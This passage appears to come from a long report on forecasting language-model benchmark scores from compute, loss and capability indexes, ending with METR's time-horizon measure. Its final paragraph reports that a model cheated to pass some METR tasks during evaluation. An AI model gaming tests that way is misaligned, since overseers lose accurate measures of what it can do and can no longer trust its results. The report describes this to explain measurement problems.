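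The 39% figure probably understates how often two-stage prediction could work. Lourie and colleagues count sudden rises as failures, but an S-curve can fit a sudden rise if some models in the ladder have already reached it. Tasks on which scores fall, or rise and then fall, are a more serious problem because no curve that always rises as loss improves can fit them. The same runs had shown a regular relationship between loss and average error over many tasks, so forecasting an average seems considerably safer than forecasting a single task.

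Some of the irregularity also comes from the design of the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two sets of training runs. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one set and followed a clean trend in the other, perhaps because of details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in only one set because the models in the other covered too narrow a range of losses.

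### Which loss to use

The choice of validation text can change which training data look better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the validation text reversed which collection looked better.

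Developers use two-stage prediction to choose training data. For instance, in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on their own cleaned web text and on rival datasets. They then extrapolated the curves to argue that their dataset's advantage over one rival would last in models with several billion parameters. Such a forecast needs a loss that is fair to both datasets, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

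In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design but different proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Ge and colleagues also compared more than 50 openly available models and found that models with similar average losses could have quite different scores.

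They attribute this to the average counting every token equally. Predicting the next word of a stock phrase takes little skill, while predicting the result of a calculation may require the model to work it out. They therefore trained a small program to weight each token so that the weighted loss predicted scores on a given test as well as possible. The table converts their mean squared errors on larger models into typical errors in percentage points.

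| Test | Weighted loss | Average loss | Loss on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | 27 | 31 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 7 | 6 | 18 |

On three of these tests, the typical error with the weighted loss was between a fifth and a third of the error with the average loss, but on HellaSwag it was slightly larger. The loss on the correct answer, the kind that Meta used, did worst on every test. But Meta was forecasting within its own family of models, whereas Ge's team had to fit one curve to families with different training data. Ge and colleagues suspect that the probability of a specific answer depends heavily on what each family was trained on.

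The weighted loss has a drawback for splitting gains into capability and conversion. Ge and colleagues used test scores to choose the weights, and each test has its own. A model therefore has one capability score for mathematics and another for reasoning, with no common scale for comparing how capability converts into success on the two tests.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached the opposite conclusion about the choice of loss. They compared several candidates, including validation loss and the log-probability of the correct answer, and nearly all accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. The two results are compatible because their models all came from one recipe, in which all kinds of loss fall together as compute grows, so any of them can be used in place of the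 others. Between families with different recipes, one model may be better at predicting code and another at predicting conversation, and the choice of text then matters a great deal.

### Predicting success without average loss

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that average loss is not enough to predict accuracy, even in fairly controlled runs. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts every token moderately well and the other predicts most tokens very well but a few very badly. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens and its accuracy so far. The network used data from the first 20% of a training run to forecast the rest.

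The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-curves based on average loss. The comparison favoured the S-curves, because Hu and colleagues gave them, but not the network, the true loss at each later point in the run. All of the 3.56-point error therefore came from converting loss into accuracy. The S-curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones, which again suggests that an accuracy curve is specific to a particular recipe.

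Most of the network's advantage came from the record of past accuracy, though. When Hu and colleagues removed all information about loss, the network kept about 90% of its improvement over the S-curves. The individual token probabilities supplied the remaining 10%. Adding the average loss to the accuracy record didn't help. Once a model has begun to succeed at a task, its past accuracy may predict its later accuracy better than its loss does.

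That option is available only after the run has started, because a developer still deciding whether to train a model has no accuracy record for it. Past accuracy also doesn't help with tasks that every existing model fails.

### Jumps that come from the marking

Even when loss measures capability well, a test's scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump in results. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, gives a perfect answer about once in 1,000 attempts. Its success rate rises to 11% at 80% accuracy per token, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy per token therefore adds 25 points to the score, compared with 11 points for going from 50% to 80%.

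Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparently sudden abilities of large models arise this way. The same models improve gradually if a test gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. In terms of the split, the capability gain was steady, and the jump was in the conversion slope.

The jump can still be real for users, because someone who needs a working ten-digit code gets no benefit from nine correct digits. And changing how answers are scored doesn't remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues point to later work in which some abilities still appeared suddenly.

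Multiple-choice tests lose information in a different way, which Schaeffer and another group of colleagues examined in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A common scoring method counts the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, so the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one.

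For example, a small model might assign a probability of 2% to the right answer to a question, 1% to the most tempting wrong answer, and 0.5% to each of two other wrong answers. The rest of its probability goes to text that isn't among the four options. The right answer has half the probability among the options, and the model is marked correct. A larger model might assign 6% to the right answer, 8% to the tempting wrong answer, and 1% to each of the other two. It is three times as likely to produce the right answer, but that answer's share among the four options has fallen to 37.5%, and the model is marked wrong.

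Schaeffer and colleagues traced this calculation step by step for five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On individual questions, the log-probability of the right answer was closely related to compute. The relationship weakened when they measured the right answer's share of the probability among the listed options, and weakened further when they converted that share to right or wrong. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers as well as that of the right one. The wrong answers can also gain probability as a model learns which answers are plausible.

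Later work suggests the problem is smaller for whole benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues studied a single training recipe and found that average accuracy across a benchmark's questions rose smoothly with compute once models were clearly better than guessing. Presumably, fluctuations on individual questions largely cancel out when a test has hundreds of questions.

The problem remains for weak models from different families. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models that almost always failed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It ranked them by how well each predicted the text of correct solutions. This ranking had essentially no relationship to the models' actual order, which came from more than 1,000 attempts per question. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, the same method did better, but its ranking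 still agreed only modestly with the actual order.

### Predicting accuracy directly

If the relationship between loss and accuracy is so fragile, a forecaster could skip it and extrapolate accuracy from compute. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 in 2023, when it forecast results on a programming test from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, compared this direct approach with two-stage prediction using models of up to 17 billion parameters. Their formula is

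−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%.

With an α of about 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves the logarithm of accuracy, so the new accuracy is the square root of the old. A model that succeeds 6.25% of the time would reach 25% with ten times the compute, then 50%, 71% and 84% with each further tenfold increase. The formula can therefore produce an S-shaped rise with only two adjustable numbers.

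Krajewski and colleagues fitted the competing methods to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested the fits on larger models. For direct prediction, they tried a power law with and without a bend, and for two-stage prediction, they tried a straight line and an S-shaped curve for accuracy.

| Method | Average relative error | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 2.0% | 1.5 |
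| Direct, power law with a bend | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| Two-stage, straight accuracy curve | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| Two-stage, S-shaped accuracy curve | 6.4% | 4.7 |

They attribute this to compounding errors. An error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy, and the accuracy curve may enlarge it and add errors of its own. They add that two-stage methods often fitted the smaller models better but still gave worse forecasts, which would suggest that chaining two fits causes the problem. But on average across benchmarks, the direct methods also fitted the smaller models more closely, so some of their advantage may come from a better choice of curve rather than from using one curve instead of two.

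The test also extrapolated less than one tenfold step, since the largest model used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit. Over that range, a simple curve through recent scores has a good chance of being right. Krajewski and colleagues found that each benchmark has a minimum amount of compute below which forecasts become unreliable, and they left out models that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Direct prediction thus works best, and is least needed, on tasks that small models can already do reasonably well.

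Predicting accuracy directly from compute also gives the forecaster only the total gain. If the larger model falls short, the forecast doesn't show whether the training run produced less capability than expected or whether the capability converted into fewer correct answers. With two-stage prediction, the developer can tell which happened by comparing the actual loss with the predicted loss. The direct curves depend on the data mixture too. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, general question answering still improved smoothly with compute, but performance on code and mathematics was no better than chance.

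### Why small errors in loss become large errors in accuracy

Forecasts over longer distances depend heavily on where the larger model falls on the accuracy curve. In the worked example above, suppose the loss curve predicts a loss 0.05 too low. At 10^19 FLOP, this error raises the predicted success rate only from 2.5% to 3%. At 10^21 FLOP, where the accuracy curve is steep, it raises the prediction from 58% to 62%, even though the error in loss is only about 2%.

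Errors of this size are hard to avoid. Qin and colleagues give a 95% interval for the floor E of 1.0 to 1.6. A curve with its floor at either end of that interval can exactly match the losses of the two small models, trained with 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. At 10^21 FLOP, the curve with a floor of 1.0 predicts a loss of 2.04 and a success rate of 66%, while the curve with a floor of 1.6 predicts a loss of 2.20 and a success rate of 50%.

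Delphi is a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters. According to Marin Community's *About Delphi* (2026), the models learned mostly from English web text and were not later trained to follow instructions. Their developers aimed for the best use of compute at each size, which makes the series unusually suitable for studying scale. In *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (May 2026), Will Held used the series to forecast the largest model's performance on GSM8K.

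The ladder's scores could not determine an accuracy curve. Every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP solved only 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K problems, and many different S-curves fit scores that close to zero. Held therefore predicted loss from the Delphi models but took the accuracy curve from other models that could already solve many of the problems.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested both versions. The forecast from small Delphi models alone was essentially a flat line near zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. With eleven outside models, the accuracy curve fitted well. But when they left enough of the larger Delphi models out of the loss curve fit, the predicted losses drifted, which made the accuracy forecast wrong too.

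The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems, which put it near the steepest part of the curve. The conversion slope is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the success rate. That product is 0.19 for the largest model but only 0.01 to 0.02 at success rates of 1% or 2%. An error in predicted loss that would have been hard to notice among the small models therefore shifted predicted accuracy ten to twenty times as much for the model that Held wanted to forecast.

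Borrowing an accuracy curve also requires someone else to have already built a more capable model. A university group can usually find one, but a company training the most capable model in the world cannot, and its forecasts matter most for anticipating new abilities. Even when outside models exist, the evidence from Hu and colleagues suggests that their accuracy curve may not apply to models trained with a different recipe.

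### Making the test easier

Van Adrichem and colleagues instead propose giving small models enough help to score above zero. For each problem, they start from a worked solution that doesn't reveal the final answer. One version of the method shows the model the first part of the solution, and another shows all of it with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model, which has seen the solution, influence each token the weaker model writes. They call the amount of help the hint level.

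Success rises smoothly as the hints increase, even for models that almost never succeed without them. When shown half the words of each solution, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP solved more than 7% of the GSM8K problems. In terms of the S-curve, hints lower the task's difficulty enough for small models to solve some problems.

Help and compute are also roughly interchangeable. van Adrichem and colleagues fit a single S-curve in which the log-odds of success depend on the logarithm of compute plus a multiple of the hint level, adjusted for a floor and a ceiling. If a certain amount of help raised success as much as two tenfold increases in compute, a 10^20 FLOP model with that help would match a 10^22 FLOP model without it. The forecaster fits the curve to small models at many hint levels, then sets the hint level to zero to predict a larger model's performance on the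 original test.

The version with the stronger model used only Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP and forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's success rate to within 3 points. An ordinary curve through the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced that error by only a point. The method needed no outside accuracy curve, but it needed an outside model to provide the help.

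The simpler hints also worked on families of released models. In one extreme case, an ordinary curve through the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would solve almost every AIME problem, but it solved 12%. The average of the two forecasts with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

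Not every way of making a test easier would do this. As a check, van Adrichem and colleagues considered giving models the right answer on a random share of problems. This would raise scores equally for every model that fails without help, so it wouldn't help identify which of them is closer to success. A hint is useful only if its benefit depends on the ability a model already has. Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, for example, were too weak to make much use of a solution revealed from the beginning. They never solved more than 12% of the problems, even when they could read everything except the answer.

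Most of the evidence comes from one controlled series of training runs at increasing compute, and the results depend on careful measurement. When van Adrichem and colleagues used a single training run at each compute level instead of averaging several where they had them, the average error of their best method on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires a correct and readable solution to every problem. Such solutions are easy to provide for school mathematics but much harder for research problems that nobody has solved.

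## Comparisons of released models: benchmark scores, compute estimates and capability indexes

Few researchers can afford to train a ladder of models up to the sizes that matter commercially, so most study models that companies have already released. Benchmark scores and estimates of training compute are public for many of these models. Released models cover a wide range of compute, and some can do hard tasks that the small models in a ladder can't. But they also differ in data, design and later training, so it is much harder to tell what the extra compute contributed.

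### The total gain on two benchmarks

The simplest comparison plots test scores against compute without separating capability gain from conversion to task success. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, did this for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics). For each tenfold increase in compute, scores rose by the 12 points mentioned at the start on GPQA Diamond and by about 17 points on MATH Level 5, though the MATH trend was much noisier.

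The 12-point figure leaves out models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Some of these models did worse than guessing on GPQA Diamond because they didn't understand the question format, so a low score in this range can reflect a failure to follow the format as well as a lack of scientific knowledge.

Neither figure isolates the effect of compute. Denain notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older models that used the same amount of compute, so better methods account for part of the difference between an old small model and a new large one. The data also exclude many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for them. It is hard to say which way this biases the slope. Adding the missing models would probably make the line steeper if they used a great deal of compute, but if they owed their scores mainly to better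 training methods, they would sit far above the line and make it less informative.

### A capability score estimated without compute

Splitting these totals requires a capability score for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one, and it is fitted without any information about compute. Ho and colleagues started from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Running every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing. People rarely run the newest models on tests from 2019, or old models on new tests.

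The method fills the gaps by using overlaps between the benchmarks that different models have taken. Suppose one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the two models are, so the method can place the easy and hard tests on the same scale even though no model took both. Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer benchmark results because those models provide too few overlaps.

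The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1. An optimisation program then adjusts all of them together until the S-curves come as close as possible to the actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The fit does not use compute. If it had assumed that more compute means more capability, finding that relationship afterwards would prove very little. When Ho and colleagues plotted the fitted capability scores against the logarithm of compute, the points rose roughly along a straight line.

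A single capability score per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the errors were partly systematic. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Two models with the same capability score can therefore have different chances of success on a task, depending on what their developers focused on.

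Newer models can still rank differently on general and software-only indexes. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with a score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index that uses only software benchmarks, Fable led by 167 to 164.

The conversion curves are least certain for the hardest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and nearly all the data come from the flat bottom of the S-curve. Forecasters have the same problem when they use a ladder of small models to predict how larger ones will perform.

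### From compute to capability and back to scores

Ho and colleagues then estimated how fast capability rises with compute. They fitted the straight line introduced earlier, capability = k·log(compute) + b, separately to each model family, whose members share much the same data and methods. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slope k was 0.18 for the original LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and the average was 0.168.

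The formula uses natural logarithms, and the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39 units of capability. The increase ranges from 0.28 to 0.46 units across the three families. On the published ECI scale, 0.39 units is roughly 10 points, or about two doublings of time horizon by Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

On WinoGrande, the common-sense test that anchors the scale, each unit of capability adds 1 to the log-odds of success. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score about 83%. Ten times the training compute with the same methods should raise this to 88%.

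Dividing Denain's totals for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 by a capability gain gives rough conversion slopes. The totals compare models of all kinds, so the capability gain should too. Ho and colleagues fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate and found a k of 0.22, or 0.51 units of capability per tenfold increase in compute. Dividing the 12-point total for GPQA Diamond by 0.51 gives about 24 points per unit of capability, and the same calculation gives 34 for MATH Level 5. Multiplying each slope by the capability gain within model families gives the expected effect of compute alone.

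| Test | Points per unit of capability | Gain per tenfold compute, same methods | Range across the three families |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, from GPT-4's level | 14 | 5 points | 4 to 5 |
| GPQA Diamond, above 10^24 FLOP | 24 | 9 points | 7 to 11 |
| MATH Level 5 | 34 | 13 points | 9 to 15 |

The capability gain is the same in every row, so the tests differ only in conversion. The last two rows are approximate because they combine figures from two different samples of models and treat curves as straight lines. They still suggest that about a quarter of Denain's 12 and 17 points came from the larger models also being better made.

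### Families that differ in efficiency

Using one value of k for everyone assumes that all developers gain the same amount of capability from extra compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made a weaker assumption. They proposed that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but that the same capability brings the same success on a task in every family. With a single capability score, their model is

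capability = θ·log(compute) + ν

log-odds of success = β·capability + α

where θ and ν belong to the family, and β and α belong to the task. The gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute is θ × β, if the logarithm is to base 10. If one family has a θ of 2 and another has a θ of 1, the first should gain twice as much log-odds from extra compute on every task.

Ruan and colleagues derived three capability scores for 77 models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of test scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first score, close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first score rose almost in a straight line with the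 logarithm of compute.

To check the conversion from capability to task success, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. Earlier researchers had described the ability to do some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, as appearing suddenly with scale. Capability scores gave far more accurate predictions than compute did. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, with good results.

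This is strong evidence that different families can share a conversion curve, but weaker evidence about the effect of more compute. The predictions for each large model started from that model's own scores on other benchmarks, so the model had to be trained first. The method can predict an existing model's score on a new test, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model also needs the family's θ, and few families have enough models to estimate it well.

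In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by assuming that all families gain skill from compute at the same rate and differ only in their starting level. One small model is then enough to estimate a new family's starting level. In their main test, they hid all but the smallest model of a family and predicted the larger ones' scores on 12 benchmarks. Their errors were usually similar to or smaller than those of other methods, including an adapted version of Ruan's. The shared rate seems a reasonable approximation, and the spread of k from 0.12 to 0.20 across Ho's three families may partly be noise, because each family has only four models.

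Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a similar model to 285 language models from 170 families. They found that about four skills described the data much better than one, which weakens the case for a single capability score. They criticise Ruan and colleagues for using so many family-specific coefficients that the fit is poor and the predictions weak. Mathematical skill was more closely related to the amount of training text (coefficient 0.77) than to the number of parameters (0.43), while common-sense reasoning was more closely related to the number of parameters (0.84) than to the amount of text (0.38). Instruction following had a weaker relationship with both, which they attribute to later training.

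The capability gain from ten times more compute depends on how a developer uses it. Training a model of the same size on ten times more text should improve mathematics more than making the model ten times larger. This affects estimates of k. Meta trained every Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, so the larger ones used more compute only because they had more parameters. A slope from that family measures the benefit of larger models on the same data, and could understate the gain from increasing both model size and data.

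Further training of a base model makes it harder to treat the conversion as fixed. Maia Polo and colleagues found that tuning models to follow instructions improved instruction following far more than differences in model size or training text did, with mixed effects on reasoning and knowledge. A tuned model uses almost the same training compute as its base model but has a different profile of skills. Maia Polo's team and Cai's team both handle this by treating the tuned version as a new family with its own starting levels. This is sensible, but it makes the assumption of a shared conversion easier to satisfy, because a family's starting levels can absorb anything unusual about how its models were trained.

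### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

A developer may care more about what a good team could achieve with a given amount of compute than about the average model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this directly, without a capability score. They collected results for about 5,000 openly available models, many of them modified versions of the same base models, and evaluated another 2,400 themselves. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve showing the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should not exceed. They used 98% instead of the maximum so that a few outliers would not determine the curve.

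They tested whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to the models released in one period and checking them against the models released in the next. The periods, mostly quarters, ran up to March 2025.

| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% | Mostly, with some early excess |
| BBH (reasoning) | 70% | Yes |
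| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MUSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA (science) | 42% | Yes |

On the four tests where the curve held, the share of later models at or below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Only 2% of models are supposed to score above the curve, so an error of 2 points could mean that twice as many did. The check also covered only one quarter, and could easily miss progress from better methods over so short a period. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units of capability a year at constant compute, which at the slope given above would raise GPQA Diamond scores by less than 2 points a quarter.

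The 2,400 additional models are a better test because they were released from April 2024 to March 2026. Nearly all of them still scored below the older curves, except in mathematics, where the best scores rose mainly among models with the most compute, with little sign of improvement among smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared their compute-based S-curves with a baseline that ignored compute and predicted the same top score for every model. On later models, the S-curves reduced the average prediction loss by only about a fifth. Much of the difference between models with similar compute comes from their data and later training, and the 98% curve describes only the top of that range.

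The curves are still more regular than the scores of base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Base models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than those trained with less. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to the best tuned models, but on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they were far below. A developer testing a base model before tuning it would therefore learn a good deal about its eventual academic knowledge but much less about its eventual mathematical ability.

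These results are evidence against a single rate of progress in methods. On MMLU-Pro, later developers seem to have got only slightly higher scores than earlier ones from the same amount of pretraining compute, so most of the improvement there can be credited to compute. In mathematics, they got much higher scores from the same amount. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of both increases may be due to compute, because developers also began training models of that size on much more text.

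### Separating compute from better methods

Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so a comparison that ignores release dates attributes the gains from both to compute. Ho and colleagues avoided this by comparing models within families. They also tried a regression on all models, with release date as a variable, to estimate how much capability changes with compute among models released at the same time.

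In their regression, capability rose by 0.37 units a year at constant compute, equivalent to a 20-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability. These two figures imply a k of about 0.12. The next table converts the three estimates of k into gains per tenfold increase in compute, using the GPQA Diamond slope from above.

| Comparison | k | Capability gain | Gain on GPQA Diamond |
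|---|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 0.51 units | 12 points |
| Models within the same family | 0.168 | 0.39 units | 9 points |
| All models, release date held fixed | 0.12 | 0.28 units | 7 points |

Holding the release date fixed removes almost half of the apparent gain from compute. The difference would make sense if models with ten times more compute came out about 0.6 years later on average. Better methods would have added 0.6 × 0.37, or 0.22 units, over that time, and the first comparison would have included this in the gain from compute.

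The lowest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate. Ho and colleagues point out that newer models tend to use more compute, so a regression can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of release date. Errors in the compute estimates also tend to flatten the slope. Some small recent models were trained on the outputs of larger ones (distillation), so their own training compute understates the compute needed to make them. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis but acknowledge that public information often doesn't reveal which models are distilled.

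Newer models may also look better made because their developers prepared them for the tests, but this probably explains only a small part of the gains. Two studies checked for it, although neither check was sensitive enough to rule out a modest effect. Ho and colleagues estimated capability twice, once from benchmarks whose results major developers had reported and once from benchmarks they hadn't. The models scored 0.12 units higher on the first set, about a third of what a tenfold increase in compute would add, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of a similar size. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked questions by asking whether models released after the 2025 AIME competition did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance.

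Because k is uncertain, so is the contribution of better methods. Capability at the frontier grew by about 0.55 units a year. If k is 0.20, as in Llama 2, better methods contributed 0.26 of this, slightly less than half. If k is 0.12, as in Llama 3.1, they contributed 0.40, or nearly three-quarters. Whether compute or methods contributed more to recent progress therefore depends on which estimate of k is used, and each estimate comes from a family of four models.

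### When better methods change the slope

All these estimates assume that better methods leave k unchanged. If some methods raise it, the lines for old and new methods spread apart as compute grows.

For example, suppose old methods have a k of 0.15, new methods have a k of 0.18, and the two are equally good at 10^21 FLOP. At 10^23 FLOP, the new methods give 0.14 more units of capability than the old ones, which would need 2.5 times as much compute to match them. At 10^25 FLOP, the difference is 0.28 units, and the old methods would need 6.3 times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.41 units with the new methods, compared with 0.35 with the old.

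The yearly rate of progress in methods then depends on the scale at which it is measured. Forecasters also can't estimate the gains from compute and methods separately and add them up, because each makes the other more valuable. A slope from older models would understate the gains from more compute. Tests on small models would also understate the value of new methods to the companies with the most compute, which fits the finding that the best mathematics scores improved mainly among the largest models.

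### How far apart the efficiency estimates are

Estimates of algorithmic progress show how uncertain the separation is. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They divide the yearly gain from methods, 0.30, by k, which gives 1.8, and e^1.8 is about 6. A lower k both raises the estimated gain from methods and shrinks the divisor, so modest differences in k become large differences in the result. Llama 2's slope implies a fourfold yearly reduction, and Llama 3.1's implies a 20-fold one. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other estimates, all roughly threefold or fourfold.

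A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), estimated algorithmic progress without using k. It tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. That compute fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average across score levels, but the median was 16-fold, and individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Ho and colleagues tried much the same method as a check on their own and got a median of 10-fold, which they considered unreliable.

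The method is sensitive to individual models. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the post's data to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The difference arose because xAI had used much more compute than it needed to, not because methods had improved tenfold in a week. An early version of the analysis gave a 200-fold reduction because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute figures for a couple of models. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged, so these two models don't explain most of the result.

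The post also differs from the family-based estimate in that it measures how little compute developers need to match an existing capability. They can do this partly by training on the outputs of the model they are trying to match. The measurement is useful for predicting how quickly a capability will spread to smaller companies. It is less useful for estimating how much a leading developer would gain from better methods, because that developer has no stronger model to learn from.

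## Measurements of task length: how small gains in reliability become longer tasks

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it eventually stops reflecting capability gains. Task length has no such limit, because METR can test a model that handles hour-long tasks on day-long ones. With METR's measurements, the split uses time horizon instead of success rate. Extra compute adds capability, which lets the model complete longer tasks.

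### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to make a total of usually about four attempts at each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate of the time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and a program that lets it act over many steps, then attempts each task about six times, and another program checks whether each attempt passes.

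METR fits an S-curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = α − β·log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, so log₂(h) = α/β. With times in minutes, a model with an α of 4.9 and a β of 0.7 has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of 1.39, which this model reaches only on tasks of 32 minutes or less.

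Each increase of 0.7 in α would double both horizons, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in task length if β stays the same. METR's standard method lets β differ between models, but Nguyen and Fithian confirm an earlier METR finding that one shared β gives better predictions on tasks left out of the fit.

A "time horizon" describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent works on it. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Repeating a task also doesn't make it longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

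### Error bars and the ceiling

Lee reports that METR put GPT-4 at 4 minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, at 40 minutes in late 2024. The interval of 5 to 66 hours mentioned earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 covers almost four doublings. METR can locate the 50% point only if the model passes some of its tasks and fails others, and METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that the latest models failed relatively few. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

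Cheating can affect the horizon estimate even more than the shortage of long tasks does. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated to pass. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

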